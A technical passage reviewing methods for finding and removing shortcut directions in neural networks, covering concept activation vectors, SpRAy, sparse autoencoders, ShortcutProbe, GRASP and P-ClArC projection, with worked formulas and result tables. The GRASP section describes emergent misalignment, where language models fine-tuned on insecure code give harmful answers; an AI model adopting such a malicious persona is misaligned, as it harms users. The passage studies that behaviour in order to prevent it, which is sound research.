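Dreyer and colleagues measured how closely several kinds of CAV align with the change in activations caused by inserting a shortcut. In VGG16, pattern CAVs, which they call signal CAVs, reached overall alignments above 90%, while the SVM, ridge, lasso and logistic CAVs stayed below 60%. For individual images, the signal CAV often had twice the alignment of the others.

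Dreyer and colleagues also computed heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most to the activation along each CAV. For the timestamp, the SVM and ridge heatmaps highlighted the right part of the picture, as the signal CAV's did, so they would not have revealed that those two CAVs pointed far from the true change.

Bareeva and colleagues compared pairs with ordinary dataset examples. The table gives the average cosine similarity between a CAV and the change in each image when the shortcut is inserted.

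| Network and shortcut | Pattern, pairs | Filter, pairs | Pattern, dataset examples | Filter, dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, green box | 0.824 | 0.101 | 0.563 | 0.042 |
| ResNet18, reflection | 0.617 | 0.343 | 0.469 | 0.328 |
| VGG16, reflection | 0.919 | 0.180 | 0.885 | 0.430 |
| EfficientNet-B0, green box | 0.859 | 0.040 | 0.854 | 0.002 |
| EfficientNet-B0, reflection | 0.655 | 0.093 | 0.332 | 0.424 |
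| EfficientNet-B0, band-aid | 0.454 | 0.054 | −0.077 | 0.080 |

The pattern CAV scores far higher whenever pairs are available, but the comparison favours it. On a set of pairs, the difference of means is the average change, so comparing it with the individual changes mostly measures how much those changes vary. The green box's score of 0.824 is probably close to the best any single direction could reach.

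The dataset examples are a fairer test, and their results are mixed. For the green box in ResNet18, the pattern CAV loses about a third of its alignment but is still much better aligned than the filter. For the band-aid in EfficientNet-B0, neither method gives a useful direction, and the pattern CAV points slightly the wrong way. The difference of means includes every average difference between the two sets, so if photographs with band-aids also show different lesions, that difference becomes part of the direction.

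The reference direction for the ISIC shortcuts is imperfect. Bareeva and colleagues used heatmaps to cut out the band-aids automatically, and a pasted band-aid may not affect the network exactly as a real one does. Low scores for these shortcuts could therefore be partly due to the pasting.

Pahde and colleagues tested every convolutional layer of VGG16 on three datasets, using timestamps on skin photographs, brighter hand X-rays, and artificial birds with exchangeable parts. The pattern CAV was closer to the true change than the filters were in all 13 layers for all three datasets. The filters separated the two sets of images better, as one would expect from the two-neuron example. Pahde and colleagues report the same tendencies for ResNet, ReXNet and EfficientNet models.

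Pahde and colleagues also compared the pattern CAV with the filters on poorer data, using the penultimate layer of VGG16. The pattern CAV remained more accurate as they gradually reduced the number of known timestamp images. When they labelled increasing numbers of clean images as containing a timestamp, the filters deteriorated quickly, while the pattern CAV stayed close to the true direction. Mislabelled clean images bring the two means closer together, which shortens the difference between them but does not necessarily change its direction.

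They also found the image regions most relevant to the neurons with the largest entries in each CAV. The pattern CAV's top neurons responded to the timestamp. Some of the filter's top neurons responded to unrelated parts of the photographs, which could mean the filter was cancelling other features.

### Consequences for testing and correcting a network

A wrong direction can mislead the search for shortcuts before any correction begins. TCAV, the test for which Been Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs, measures the fraction of images containing the concept for which a small step along the CAV would raise the score of a class. A result of 0.5 indicates no consistent influence, and results near 0 or 1 indicate a strong one.

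Suppose the head in the two-neuron example uses only the second neuron. The shortcut changes only the first neuron, so it can't affect the output. A step along the pattern CAV (1, 0) correctly leaves the score unchanged, whereas a step along the filter (1, −0.8) lowers the score for every image. With the filter, the test would therefore wrongly show that the shortcut has a strong negative influence. Pahde and colleagues demonstrate the same error in a simulation, where the apparent influence depends on the direction of the noise.

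They also used artificial birds to test for the opposite error, understating a concept's influence. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and all other parts were random, so a network that classified the birds correctly had to use the defining part. With pattern CAVs, TCAV detected the greatest possible influence for every class in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. Filter CAVs understated this influence, in some cases because noise from elsewhere in the image outweighed the response to the part. In ResNet18, all the CAVs gave perfect scores.

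Pahde and colleagues made the corrections with RR-ClArC, which fine-tunes the head with a penalty for responding to movement along the CAV. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma photographs in the training data, then measured accuracy on test photographs without a timestamp (clean accuracy) and on the same photographs with a timestamp added to each (biased accuracy). They did the same for the band-aids that occur naturally in ISIC2019. The table shows the biased accuracy of four networks. The last is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches.

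| Network | Timestamp: uncorrected | SVM | Pattern | Band-aid: uncorrected | SVM | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ResNet50 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

For the timestamp in VGG16, the choice of direction determines whether the correction barely works or recovers most of the lost accuracy. The pattern CAV reduced the share of the heatmap on the timestamp from 0.62 to 0.26, while the SVM reduced it only to 0.55. With the pattern CAV, clean accuracy fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. Its advantage is much smaller in the other networks. In the vision transformer, logistic regression reached 0.72, about the same as the pattern CAV.

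The choice of direction hardly affected accuracy for the real band-aid, probably because these networks relied on it very little even before correction. ResNet50, for example, had an accuracy of 0.87 on clean photographs and 0.82 on photographs with a pasted band-aid, so a correction could recover little. The direction did matter in the heatmaps that Pahde and colleagues computed for VGG16. The share of the heatmap on the band-aid fell from 0.51 to 0.46 with the SVM and to 0.31 with the pattern CAV, although the two corrected networks were almost equally accurate.

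Correcting a network with a poor direction can also reduce its accuracy on clean images. Pahde and colleagues brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one of five age groups, so that brightness became a shortcut to that group. In VGG16, correction with the SVM direction raised accuracy on biased images from 0.50 to 0.70 but reduced accuracy on clean images from 0.78 to 0.69. Correction with the pattern direction raised accuracy on biased images to 0.75 and left accuracy on clean images at 0.78.

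The pattern CAV does not always perform best. In an earlier version of *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) corrected a ResNet18 for the brightness shortcut and reached a biased accuracy of 0.67 with the pattern CAV, against 0.74 with logistic regression. They suspect that other useful signals were correlated with the shortcut's direction. For the timestamp shortcut, the pattern CAV raised a ResNet18's biased accuracy from 0.54 to 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the best filter, but clean accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.76.

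The two versions also differ on how badly filters perform. For brightness in EfficientNet-B0, the SVM correction raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.50 in the earlier version and to 0.75 in the later one. Something about the correction must have changed, possibly the layer, since the earlier version always used the network's last convolutional layer and the later one allowed any of the last three. Whatever the cause, a comparison of CAVs at one layer and setting may not hold for others.

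### When a filter is the better tool

Filters are better for detecting whether an image contains the shortcut, because cancelling the other features helps with this task. Pahde and colleagues give the example of concept bottleneck models, which convert the activations into scores for concepts that people can name and then classify the image from those scores. These models need accurate scores, and it matters little whether the weights behind them match the direction in which a concept moves the activations.

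Some corrections need both kinds of CAV. Bareeva and colleagues built a correction that edits the activations only if the image seems to contain a shortcut. They used an SVM to detect the shortcut, and a pattern CAV computed from pairs as the direction to remove.

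## Finding the shortcut direction without shortcut labels

Computing a CAV requires labels for which images contain the shortcut. These labels are often missing, either because labelling thousands of photographs by hand is expensive or because nobody has noticed the shortcut yet. Several methods instead estimate the direction from other evidence, such as the network's heatmaps, its mistakes, or the changes that fine-tuning makes to its weights.

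This evidence isn't enough to identify a shortcut. Suppose two features predict the label perfectly in the training data and the network uses both. Which one is the shortcut depends on the task, so every method either assumes some difference between shortcuts and legitimate features, such as shortcuts being simpler, or lets a person decide.

### Grouping images by their heatmaps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by the evidence behind their classification. It begins with a heatmap for every image. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces these by starting at the output and passing it back through the network, one layer at a time. If neuron i contributes zᵢⱼ to the input of neuron j, its share of the relevance is

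Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

For example, if two neurons contribute 4 and 2 to an output of 6, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. If two pixels feed the first neuron in the proportion 3 to 1, they receive 3 and 1 of its relevance. The relevances in each layer add up to 6.

The next steps find groups of similar heatmaps. As Delzer and Bender explain, one option is to give each pair of heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ the similarity

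sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how close two heatmaps must be to count as similar, and to set the similarity to zero unless one is among the other's nearest neighbours. The result is a graph that links images with similar heatmaps. From the matrix S of similarities and the diagonal matrix D of its row sums, one computes L = I − D⁻¹S and takes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each image's entries in these eigenvectors become its new coordinates.

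These coordinates are useful for finding groups of images. If the graph consists of separate pieces, L has one eigenvalue of zero for each piece, and the matching eigenvectors can be chosen to be constant on each piece, so all images in a piece get the same coordinates. With real data, the pieces are loosely connected and the points spread out a little. The number of eigenvalues before a large gap suggests how many groups there are. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) feeds the coordinates into t-SNE or UMAP, which draw them as a two-dimensional map for a person to inspect.

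Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older kind of classifier, based on Fisher vectors, using horse photographs from the standard PASCAL VOC 2007 image collection. They found four groups of heatmaps. One group highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted a source tag in the corner of the picture, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Pasting the tag into a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse".

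SpRAy also found a shortcut that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they looked through a neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image. The padding made each picture square, and for aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue. Changing it strongly affected the network's output.

The groups correspond to the network's strategies, and a person has to decide which strategies are shortcuts. This is easy for the source tag but harder for the hurdles, which do tend to appear near horses. A person can judge a shortcut only if it forms its own group. If every horse picture had a tag and all the heatmaps highlighted it, there would be only one group and nothing to compare it with.

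### From suspicious images to a direction

Once someone has picked out a suspicious group, they can treat its images as containing the shortcut and the rest of the class as clean, then compute a CAV as before. Delzer and Bender recommend using images from a single class, because a direction computed across classes would mix the shortcut with features that legitimately distinguish the classes. SpRAy suits this approach because it usually examines one class at a time. The CAV can still reflect other differences between the two sets of images.

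In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues combined SpRAy with a second way of finding suspicious images, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP). CRP passes relevance back through one chosen channel at a time. For each channel, it shows the images in which that channel mattered most and darkens the parts that did not matter. If the parts left visible show band-aids, a person can label those images as containing band-aids.

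CRP showed that the bone-age networks used the "L" markers, but SpRAy produced no group for them. Perhaps this is because the clue is the marker's size, so the heatmaps highlight the marker whatever the child's age. Delzer and Bender also report that SpRAy works poorly for complex features and for very rare combinations of class and shortcut. A weakness of CRP is that many channels respond to more than one concept.

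The first batch of labels doesn't have to be complete. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues compute a CAV from the shortcut images already found, then use it to score the images labelled as clean and look for missed examples. They then compute a new CAV from the corrected labels. This should work reasonably well with pattern CAVs, which stayed close to the true direction even when few timestamp images were labelled.

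A CAV can also locate the shortcut within an image. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues multiply each activation by the matching entry of the CAV and pass the products back to the pixels with LRP. This gives a heatmap of the band-aid, which they turn into a mask to cut the band-aid out. Pasting the cut-out band-aid into clean photographs produces the pairs that give the best CAVs.

They went through this cycle three times with a VGG16 trained on skin lesions, correcting for skin markers, then band-aids, then rulers. The corrections penalised the network's attention to the masked areas. Correcting for skin markers alone reduced the share of the heatmap on band-aids from 45.5% to 35.0%, probably because the network represents the two with overlapping features. The second correction reduced it to 16.8%, and the band-aid images that SpRAy had grouped together no longer formed a cluster.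 Accuracy on photographs with pasted band-aids rose only from 71.5% to 74.5% over the three rounds, while accuracy on the original test set stayed at about 80%.

### Choosing from a dictionary of directions

A sparse autoencoder offers many candidate directions at once. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …, in which few of the strengths fᵢ are large for any one input. This is the sum that the superposition hypothesis describes, and the hope is that each direction vᵢ corresponds to one concept. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths,

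‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|,

where â is the reconstruction. Switching off a feature removes fᵢvᵢ from the sum. If the feature is inactive on clean images, this leaves them unchanged, whereas projection also removes whatever part of a clean image lies along the direction.

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before the last layer. They used a small labelled set to measure how strongly each feature correlated with the shortcut's presence, switched off the 1% with the highest correlations, and passed the reconstruction to the original head. The method still requires labels, but as few as 25 for each combination of class and shortcut.

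They tested the method on ISIC and on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The table gives the worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy across the combinations of class and shortcut. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), a competing method, retrains the last layer on a balanced set of images.

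| Network and data | Uncorrected | Autoencoder, 25 labels per group | DFR, 25 labels per group | Autoencoder, 200 labels per group | DFR, 200 labels per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ISIC | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| ResNet50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |

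The autoencoder needed far fewer labels than DFR in ResNet50 on ISIC, but it did worse than DFR in AlexNet on Waterbirds at every number of labels. Balanced sampling matters because, with equal numbers from every group, the shortcut is uncorrelated with the class, so a high correlation with the shortcut doesn't simply reflect the diagnosis. Labels from one class have the same advantage. Ahsan and colleagues still reached 74.3% in ResNet50 using only benign images, with and without patches, which is encouraging for archives like ISIC that lack one of the combinations of class and shortcut.

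Accuracy rose quickly as Ahsan and colleagues switched off the first features, then stayed about level until they had switched off more than 70% of the features. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. It also means that good accuracy after the correction does not show that every feature they removed represented the shortcut.

SHIFT, which *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced for language models, works without prior knowledge of the shortcut. It finds the features that causally affect a classifier's output. A person then looks at the text that activates each feature and switches off the ones that should be irrelevant. In an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a classifier infers whether someone is a doctor or a nurse partly from gender. The person would remove a feature that detects feminine pronouns and keep one that detects medical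 vocabulary, even if both predicted the profession equally well.

Automated versions of SHIFT tend to need shortcut labels again. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also predicted professions from biographies, but instead of asking a person which features to remove, it switched off the 1 to 200 features that contributed most to predicting gender. This requires knowing that gender is the problem and having labels for it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the person with a language model that filtered out features it judged uninterpretable. Scores with and without this filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the filter made little difference to how the autoencoders ranked. But judging whether a feature is interpretable is easier than deciding whether the task should depend on it.

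### Assuming that shortcuts are simple

*Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) is an older approach that is meant to separate the shortcut during training. It uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. It divides this list into a small part z₁ and a larger part z₂. The reconstruction uses both parts, but a classifier trained at the same time can use only z₁.

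Yang and colleagues assumed that a shortcut takes little information to describe. Because z₁ can hold little information, the most compact way to predict the label would then be to store the shortcut there, leaving z₂ to describe the rest of the image. After training, they discarded the classifier and trained a new one on z₂ alone.

They tested this on coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in training. On test images with a different colour correlation, an ordinary classifier scored 17.8% and the classifier on z₂ scored 72.4%.

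Nothing in the training objective distinguishes a shortcut from a simple legitimate feature. If the shape of a lesion were easier to encode than a band-aid, the shape would end up in z₁ and the new classifier could not use it. A person can check what z₁ encodes by holding it fixed, filling z₂ with random numbers, and looking at the reconstructions. When Yang and colleagues tried this on faces with a blue square in the corner, the faces changed but the square remained, which showed that z₁ encoded the square.

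Real images were harder. On chest X-rays from two sources with different rates of pneumonia, worst-group accuracy rose from 10.3% to 57.8%, but average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%. Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to an autoencoder that does not model X-rays well enough. They also note that some shortcuts are not simple, such as the whole background in Waterbirds.

### Learning a subspace from the network's mistakes

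*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for the shortcut in an already trained network by comparing its correct and incorrect predictions. If the network classifies both a duck on a lake and a sparrow on a lake as waterbirds, something the two images share may have caused the error. The method searches for a subspace that captures what such images have in common.

It represents the subspace with a matrix A whose K columns span it, and projects activations a onto it with

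Pa = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀa.

The projection P keeps only the part of the activations a that lies in the shortcut subspace, which is the part P-ClArC subtracts. Zheng and colleagues fit A so that the head makes the same prediction y from Pa alone as from the full activations, whether or not the image belongs to class y. A second term, η‖Pa − a‖², keeps Pa close to a.

They then freeze the subspace and retrain the last layer to predict the correct class well from the full activations but poorly from the projected activations Pa alone. To do this, they minimise λ times the loss on the full activations divided by the loss on Pa.

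The images must be held out from training, because the network classifies most of its training images correctly. To get enough errors, Zheng and colleagues sort the held-out images in each class by loss and treat the higher-loss half as approximately the misclassified ones. They keep the images with the most confident predictions.

With a ResNet50, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA, where the task is to predict hair colour and the shortcut is gender, and from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays in which race and gender are the shortcuts, it rose from 22.0% to 75.0%, but average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.0%. The method also raised worst-group accuracy on text, from 58.5% to 79.9% on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and mentions of groups such as Muslims act as shortcuts.

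These gains don't prove that the subspace contained the shortcut, because when Zheng and colleagues used a random subspace on CheXpert, the correction still did better than using no penalty. Some of the improvement must therefore come from something other than finding the right directions. The best number of columns was six, which matches the number of race and gender combinations in the data, but this is only one result from one dataset.

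The method recognises a shortcut as a feature that leads to the same prediction for different classes. Legitimate features can do this too. If a network classifies a benign mole as malignant because it has the irregular border of a melanoma, the border would be a candidate for the subspace. Some shortcuts also cause few mistakes that the method can use. ISIC contains no malignant lesions next to a patch, so the only mistakes that reveal the shortcut are benign lesions that the network classifies as malignant because they have no patch. Nobody inspects the subspace during the process, and Zheng and colleagues choose the settings by the accuracy on the worst class.

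### Reading the direction from a fine-tuning update

If a network picks up a shortcut during fine-tuning, the change in its weights may reveal the shortcut's direction. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) developed this idea for language models in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. One of their examples is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They suggest that the training examples teach both the task and the persona of a malicious programmer. Jan Betley and colleagues had earlier found that fine-tuning on the same code with an educational framing did not have this effect.

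The method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction ΔW. Like any matrix, ΔW can be written as a sum of pieces σuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors and σ ≥ 0 is the size of the piece. Each piece responds to inputs along v and moves the layer's output along u. The u and v of the largest piece are the top singular vectors, u₁ and v₁, and the claim is that they identify the shortcut.

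The proof treats ΔW as proportional to the sum of the gradients from N training examples, and assumes that each gradient is a shortcut part plus a task part. It makes three further assumptions:

- The shortcut part is always a positive multiple of the same matrix u_S v_Sᵀ, with an average strength of α.
- The task part is an average matrix μ plus random noise of size at most τ, and μ is spread about evenly over r separate directions because the task is varied.
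- The shortcut is much stronger than the task and the noise, meaning that α is much larger than both ‖μ‖ and τ/√N. Here ‖μ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of μ.

The third assumption reflects the idea that a shortcut surprises the pretrained model. A model that already writes reasonable code has less to learn about coding than about sounding malicious. Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 states that

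|u₁ · u_S| |v₁ · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(α√r) − O(τ/(α√N)).

The last term shrinks as the number of examples grows, but the middle one does not. If ‖μ‖ is half of α and the task is spread over 25 directions, the middle term is 0.2. With enough data, the product is then at least 0.8, so each estimated vector is within about 37 degrees of the true one. If the task uses only one direction, the bound drops to zero and guarantees nothing.

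If we ignore the noise, the size of ΔW along the shortcut's own vectors is at least N(α − ‖μ‖/√r), because the task can cancel at most N‖μ‖/√r of the shortcut's contribution. The size along the top singular vectors must be at least as large. Along them, the shortcut contributes Nα times the product of the two cosines, and the task adds at most N‖μ‖/√r. Comparing the two expressions gives the bound.

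Gilligan-Lee and colleagues then discard the first fine-tuned model and start again from the original one. This time, before each training step, they replace the gradient G at every corrected matrix with

G − (u₁ᵀGv₁)u₁v₁ᵀ.

This is orthogonal projection again, applied to gradients instead of activations. It keeps u₁ᵀWv₁ approximately constant, so fine-tuning can't strengthen the link from v₁ to u₁, but anything the pretrained model already represented along u₁ remains. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning deletes directions from the activations during training. Projecting the gradients is gentler, but an update that responds to another input direction can still move the output along u₁, so it doesn't make the rest of the model invariant along u₁.

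The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with this method, called GRASP, on three datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted behaviour, ordinary | Unwanted behaviour, GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% misaligned answers | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% misaligned answers | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | 0.473 probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.397 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

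The percentages of misaligned answers exclude incoherent ones. Zero misaligned answers among 800 is a strong result, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. For insecure code, GRASP also did better than a direction computed from labelled answers, which left 3.3% of answers misaligned after two passes through the data. The political result is weaker, because even the corrected model leaned further right and gave poorer financial advice than the original model, which had a 0.336 probability of leaning right and scored 1.69 for the substance of its advice before any fine-tuning.

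GRASP treats the most concentrated change in the weights as the shortcut. A narrow, unfamiliar task could produce the same pattern, and the projection would then prevent the model from learning that task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets on which their assumptions were plausible, and they recommend inspecting the top singular vectors and using domain knowledge to decide whether to remove them. They also suggest checking for a clear gap between the first two singular values. In the medical and political experiments, the first was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times as large as the second, respectively.

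### Describing the shortcut in words

Models such as CLIP represent images and text in the same space, so text descriptions can supply a direction without labelled images. For example, subtracting the vector for "a bird on land" from the vector for "a bird on water" gives a candidate direction for the background. This resembles subtracting "he" from "she" in word embeddings, except that the direction comes from text and is then removed from the vectors of photographs.

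*Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (2023) presents RoboShot, which uses a language model to describe harmful and helpful features. RoboShot projects out the directions for harmful features and amplifies those for helpful ones, without further training of the image model. Doing both often worked better than doing either alone. The method also worked when less powerful language models wrote the descriptions.

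Here the distinction between shortcuts and legitimate features comes from general knowledge. A language model can suggest that the background should not determine a bird's species, even if background and shape are equally predictive in the data. It is less likely to suggest that coloured patches appear only beside benign moles in one archive, because that pattern is specific to the archive. A person who has seen the photographs could write the description instead. Checking the direction on pairs of images would still be useful, since adding a patch to a photograph may move its vector differently from adding the word "patch" to a caption.

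## Projecting the direction out when the model is used

P-ClArC removes the estimated shortcut direction h from the activations every time the network processes an input, without changing the network's weights. This guarantees that the output no longer depends on movement along h. However, a real band-aid in an image rarely moves the activations exactly along h. In tests, P-ClArC has repaired some classifiers almost completely and ruined others.

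### The formula and its place in the network

P-ClArC replaces the activations a of every input with

a′ = a − h hᵀ(a − m),

where h has length one and m is now the mean activations of clean examples. The product hᵀ(a − m) is the dot product of h and a − m, so it measures how far the input lies from the average clean example along h. Subtracting that many steps of h puts every input at the same level along h and leaves everything at right angles to h alone.

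The projection is an extra layer between the feature extractor and the head, so the corrected network is g(a′(x)). The layer needs to store only h and m. It runs on every input, whether or not the input contains the shortcut, although a later variant, R-ClArC, applies it conditionally.

The mole from the earlier example had activations (2, 1, 3) without a band-aid and (5, 5, 3) with one, and the shortcut direction was h = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose the average activations of clean photographs are m = (3, 1.5, 2), which lies 3 units along h. The photograph with the band-aid lies 7 units along h, so P-ClArC moves it back by 4h = (2.4, 3.2, 0) to (2.6, 1.8, 3). The clean photograph lies 2 units along h, so P-ClArC moves it forward by h, also to (2.6, 1.8, 3).

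Plain projection, which uses zero in place of m, would map both photographs to (0.8, −0.6, 3). This removes the shortcut equally well, but it gives the head activations unlike those it was trained on. In a layer whose activations are never negative, for example, −0.6 could not normally occur. The head with weights (1, 1, 1) gives the average clean photograph a score of 6.5. P-ClArC leaves this score unchanged, while plain projection lowers it to 2.3, which could move it across the decision threshold.

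If clean inputs did not vary along h, P-ClArC would leave them unchanged. In the example, it moved the clean mole by one unit because the mole's value along h was not average. The choice of clean examples also matters. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, where Christopher Anders and colleagues introduced ClArC, m is the mean of the clean images in the class that has the shortcut. If clean images from another class usually lie at a different level along h, P-ClArC moves them to a level typical of the wrong class.

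### Several shortcuts at once

For several shortcuts, Bareeva and colleagues put the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V and compute

a′ = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − m).

Here m is the average over only the examples that contain none of the shortcuts. The formula gives the point a′ closest to a that matches m along every direction, so Vᵀ(a′ − m) = 0. The shortest move from a to that point is a linear combination of the directions, so a′ = a − Vλ for some list of coefficients λ. Substituting this into the condition gives VᵀVλ = Vᵀ(a − m), and solving for λ gives the formula.

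The matrix VᵀV contains the dot products between the directions. If the directions are perpendicular unit vectors, it is the identity matrix and has no effect. But shortcut directions usually overlap, so without the factor (VᵀV)⁻¹ the correction would subtract the overlap more than once.

Suppose band-aids have the direction v₁ = (1, 0, 0), rulers have the direction v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and an image has a − m = (1, 0, 2). Its component along v₁ is 1 and its component along v₂ is 0.6. Subtracting both parts takes away (1.36, 0.48, 0) and leaves (−0.36, −0.48, 2), which overshoots in both directions. Removing v₂ first and then v₁ leaves (0, −0.48, 2), which still has a component of −0.384 along v₂. With the factor, the coefficients are 1 and 0, and the result is (0, 0, 2), which is at right angles to both directions.

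The inverse exists only if no direction is a linear combination of the others. If two directions are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 for example, the entries of the inverse are about 50 in size. The correction then removes a second dimension, the small difference between the two estimated directions, and this difference may be mostly noise.

Removing each additional direction can also remove useful information. When Bareeva and colleagues removed ten shortcuts at once from a VGG16 trained on images of artificial birds, its accuracy on clean images fell from 91.8% to 4.6%.

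### What the projection guarantees

The corrected network is exactly invariant along h. To prove this, move the activations by any amount c along h and apply the formula:

(a + ch) − h hᵀ(a + ch − m) = a + ch − h hᵀ(a − m) − ch(hᵀh).

Because h has length one, hᵀh = 1, so the two terms with c cancel and leave a′. The head receives the same activations as before, so it gives the same output. The proof holds for any head, with any number of nonlinear layers. The same argument works for V, where the correction cancels any combination of V's columns.

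The proof also makes no assumption about what h represents, so projecting out a random direction makes a network just as invariant along that direction. However, the formula requires h to have length 1. If h is not rescaled and its length is 0.9, the formula removes only 81% of any movement along it.

For a linear head, projecting the activations is equivalent to projecting the weights. A head with weights w and constant b computes

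w · a′ + b = w · a − (w · h)(h · (a − m)) + b = w′ · a + b′,

where w′ = w − (w · h)h and b′ = b + (w · h)(h · m).

The new weights are the old ones with their component along h removed. With w = (1, 1, 1) and b = 0, the new weights are (0.16, −0.12, 1) and the new constant is 4.2. Both versions of the mole now score 7.4, the same score the original head gives for (2.6, 1.8, 3). Engineers can therefore edit the weights once and leave out the extra layer. The choice of m affects only the constant.

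The same substitution works for the first layer of a deeper head if that layer is linear. It also works when an averaging step comes before the linear layer, as in ResNet18, because projecting at every position and then averaging gives the same result as averaging and then projecting.

Editing the weights gives the same outputs as editing the activations, but it leaves the shortcut in the activations, where a new head could learn it again. If the activations are edited instead, a new head can use only whatever part of the shortcut the projection missed.

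### What survives when someone adds a real shortcut

A prediction that is invariant along h can still change when a band-aid is added, because the projection removes only the part of the band-aid's effect that lies along h. If that effect has a cosine similarity of s with h, a fraction √(1 − s²) of its length remains after the projection, by Pythagoras. For the green box in the ResNet18 of Bareeva and colleagues, this fraction is about 0.57 with the pattern CAV (s = 0.824) and 0.99 with the filter CAV (s = 0.101), so projecting out the filter CAV hardly removes the green box.

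The remaining effect on the output depends on the head's weights as well as the length left after the projection. Suppose a band-aid changes the activations by (3, 4, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with h. The projection leaves (0, 0, 1), about 20% of the original length. With weights (1, 1, 1), the band-aid's effect on the score drops from 8 to 1. But a head with weights (0, 0, 8) uses only the third neuron, so the effect stays at 8.

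Nonlinear layers can also use information about the shortcut that a linear head would miss after projection. In the earlier example with two neurons, projection left the band-aid photographs at (0, 2) and (0, −2) and the clean ones at (0, 0). A linear head cannot separate the band-aid photographs from the clean ones with a single threshold, because the clean point lies halfway between the two band-aid points. A head with one more layer can compute the absolute value of the second activation, using one unit for positive values and another for negative ones. The result is 2 for every band-aid photograph and 0 for every clean one.

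### The original experiments

Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC with filter CAVs from an SVM. Comparisons with pattern CAVs had not yet shown how badly filters can miss the true direction. They began with handwritten digits, colouring 20% of the images in a class so that colour became a shortcut. When they coloured test images from all classes, the corrected networks were more accurate than the originals, though accuracy varied a lot between classes. Projecting out random directions instead made the networks considerably worse, so the gain depended on finding a meaningful direction.

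Natural shortcuts such as band-aids are harder to insert into images, so Anders and colleagues shifted the activations along the CAV instead. They used a VGG16 trained on ISIC photographs, where band-aids appear only beside melanocytic nevi, a benign kind of mole. At the deepest of the three layers they tried, the shift raised the average predicted probability of a nevus from 0.51 to 0.94 and reduced the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11. P-ClArC brought the two probabilities back to 0.52 and 0.96.

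This recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because P-ClArC cancels movement along h whatever h represents. At the input layer, the shift reduced the probability of a nevus to 0.00, so the direction clearly did not represent something the network associated with nevi. Yet P-ClArC still raised the probability of the correct class from 0.38 to 0.83. Anders and colleagues recognised that they needed separate evidence that the CAV represented band-aids.

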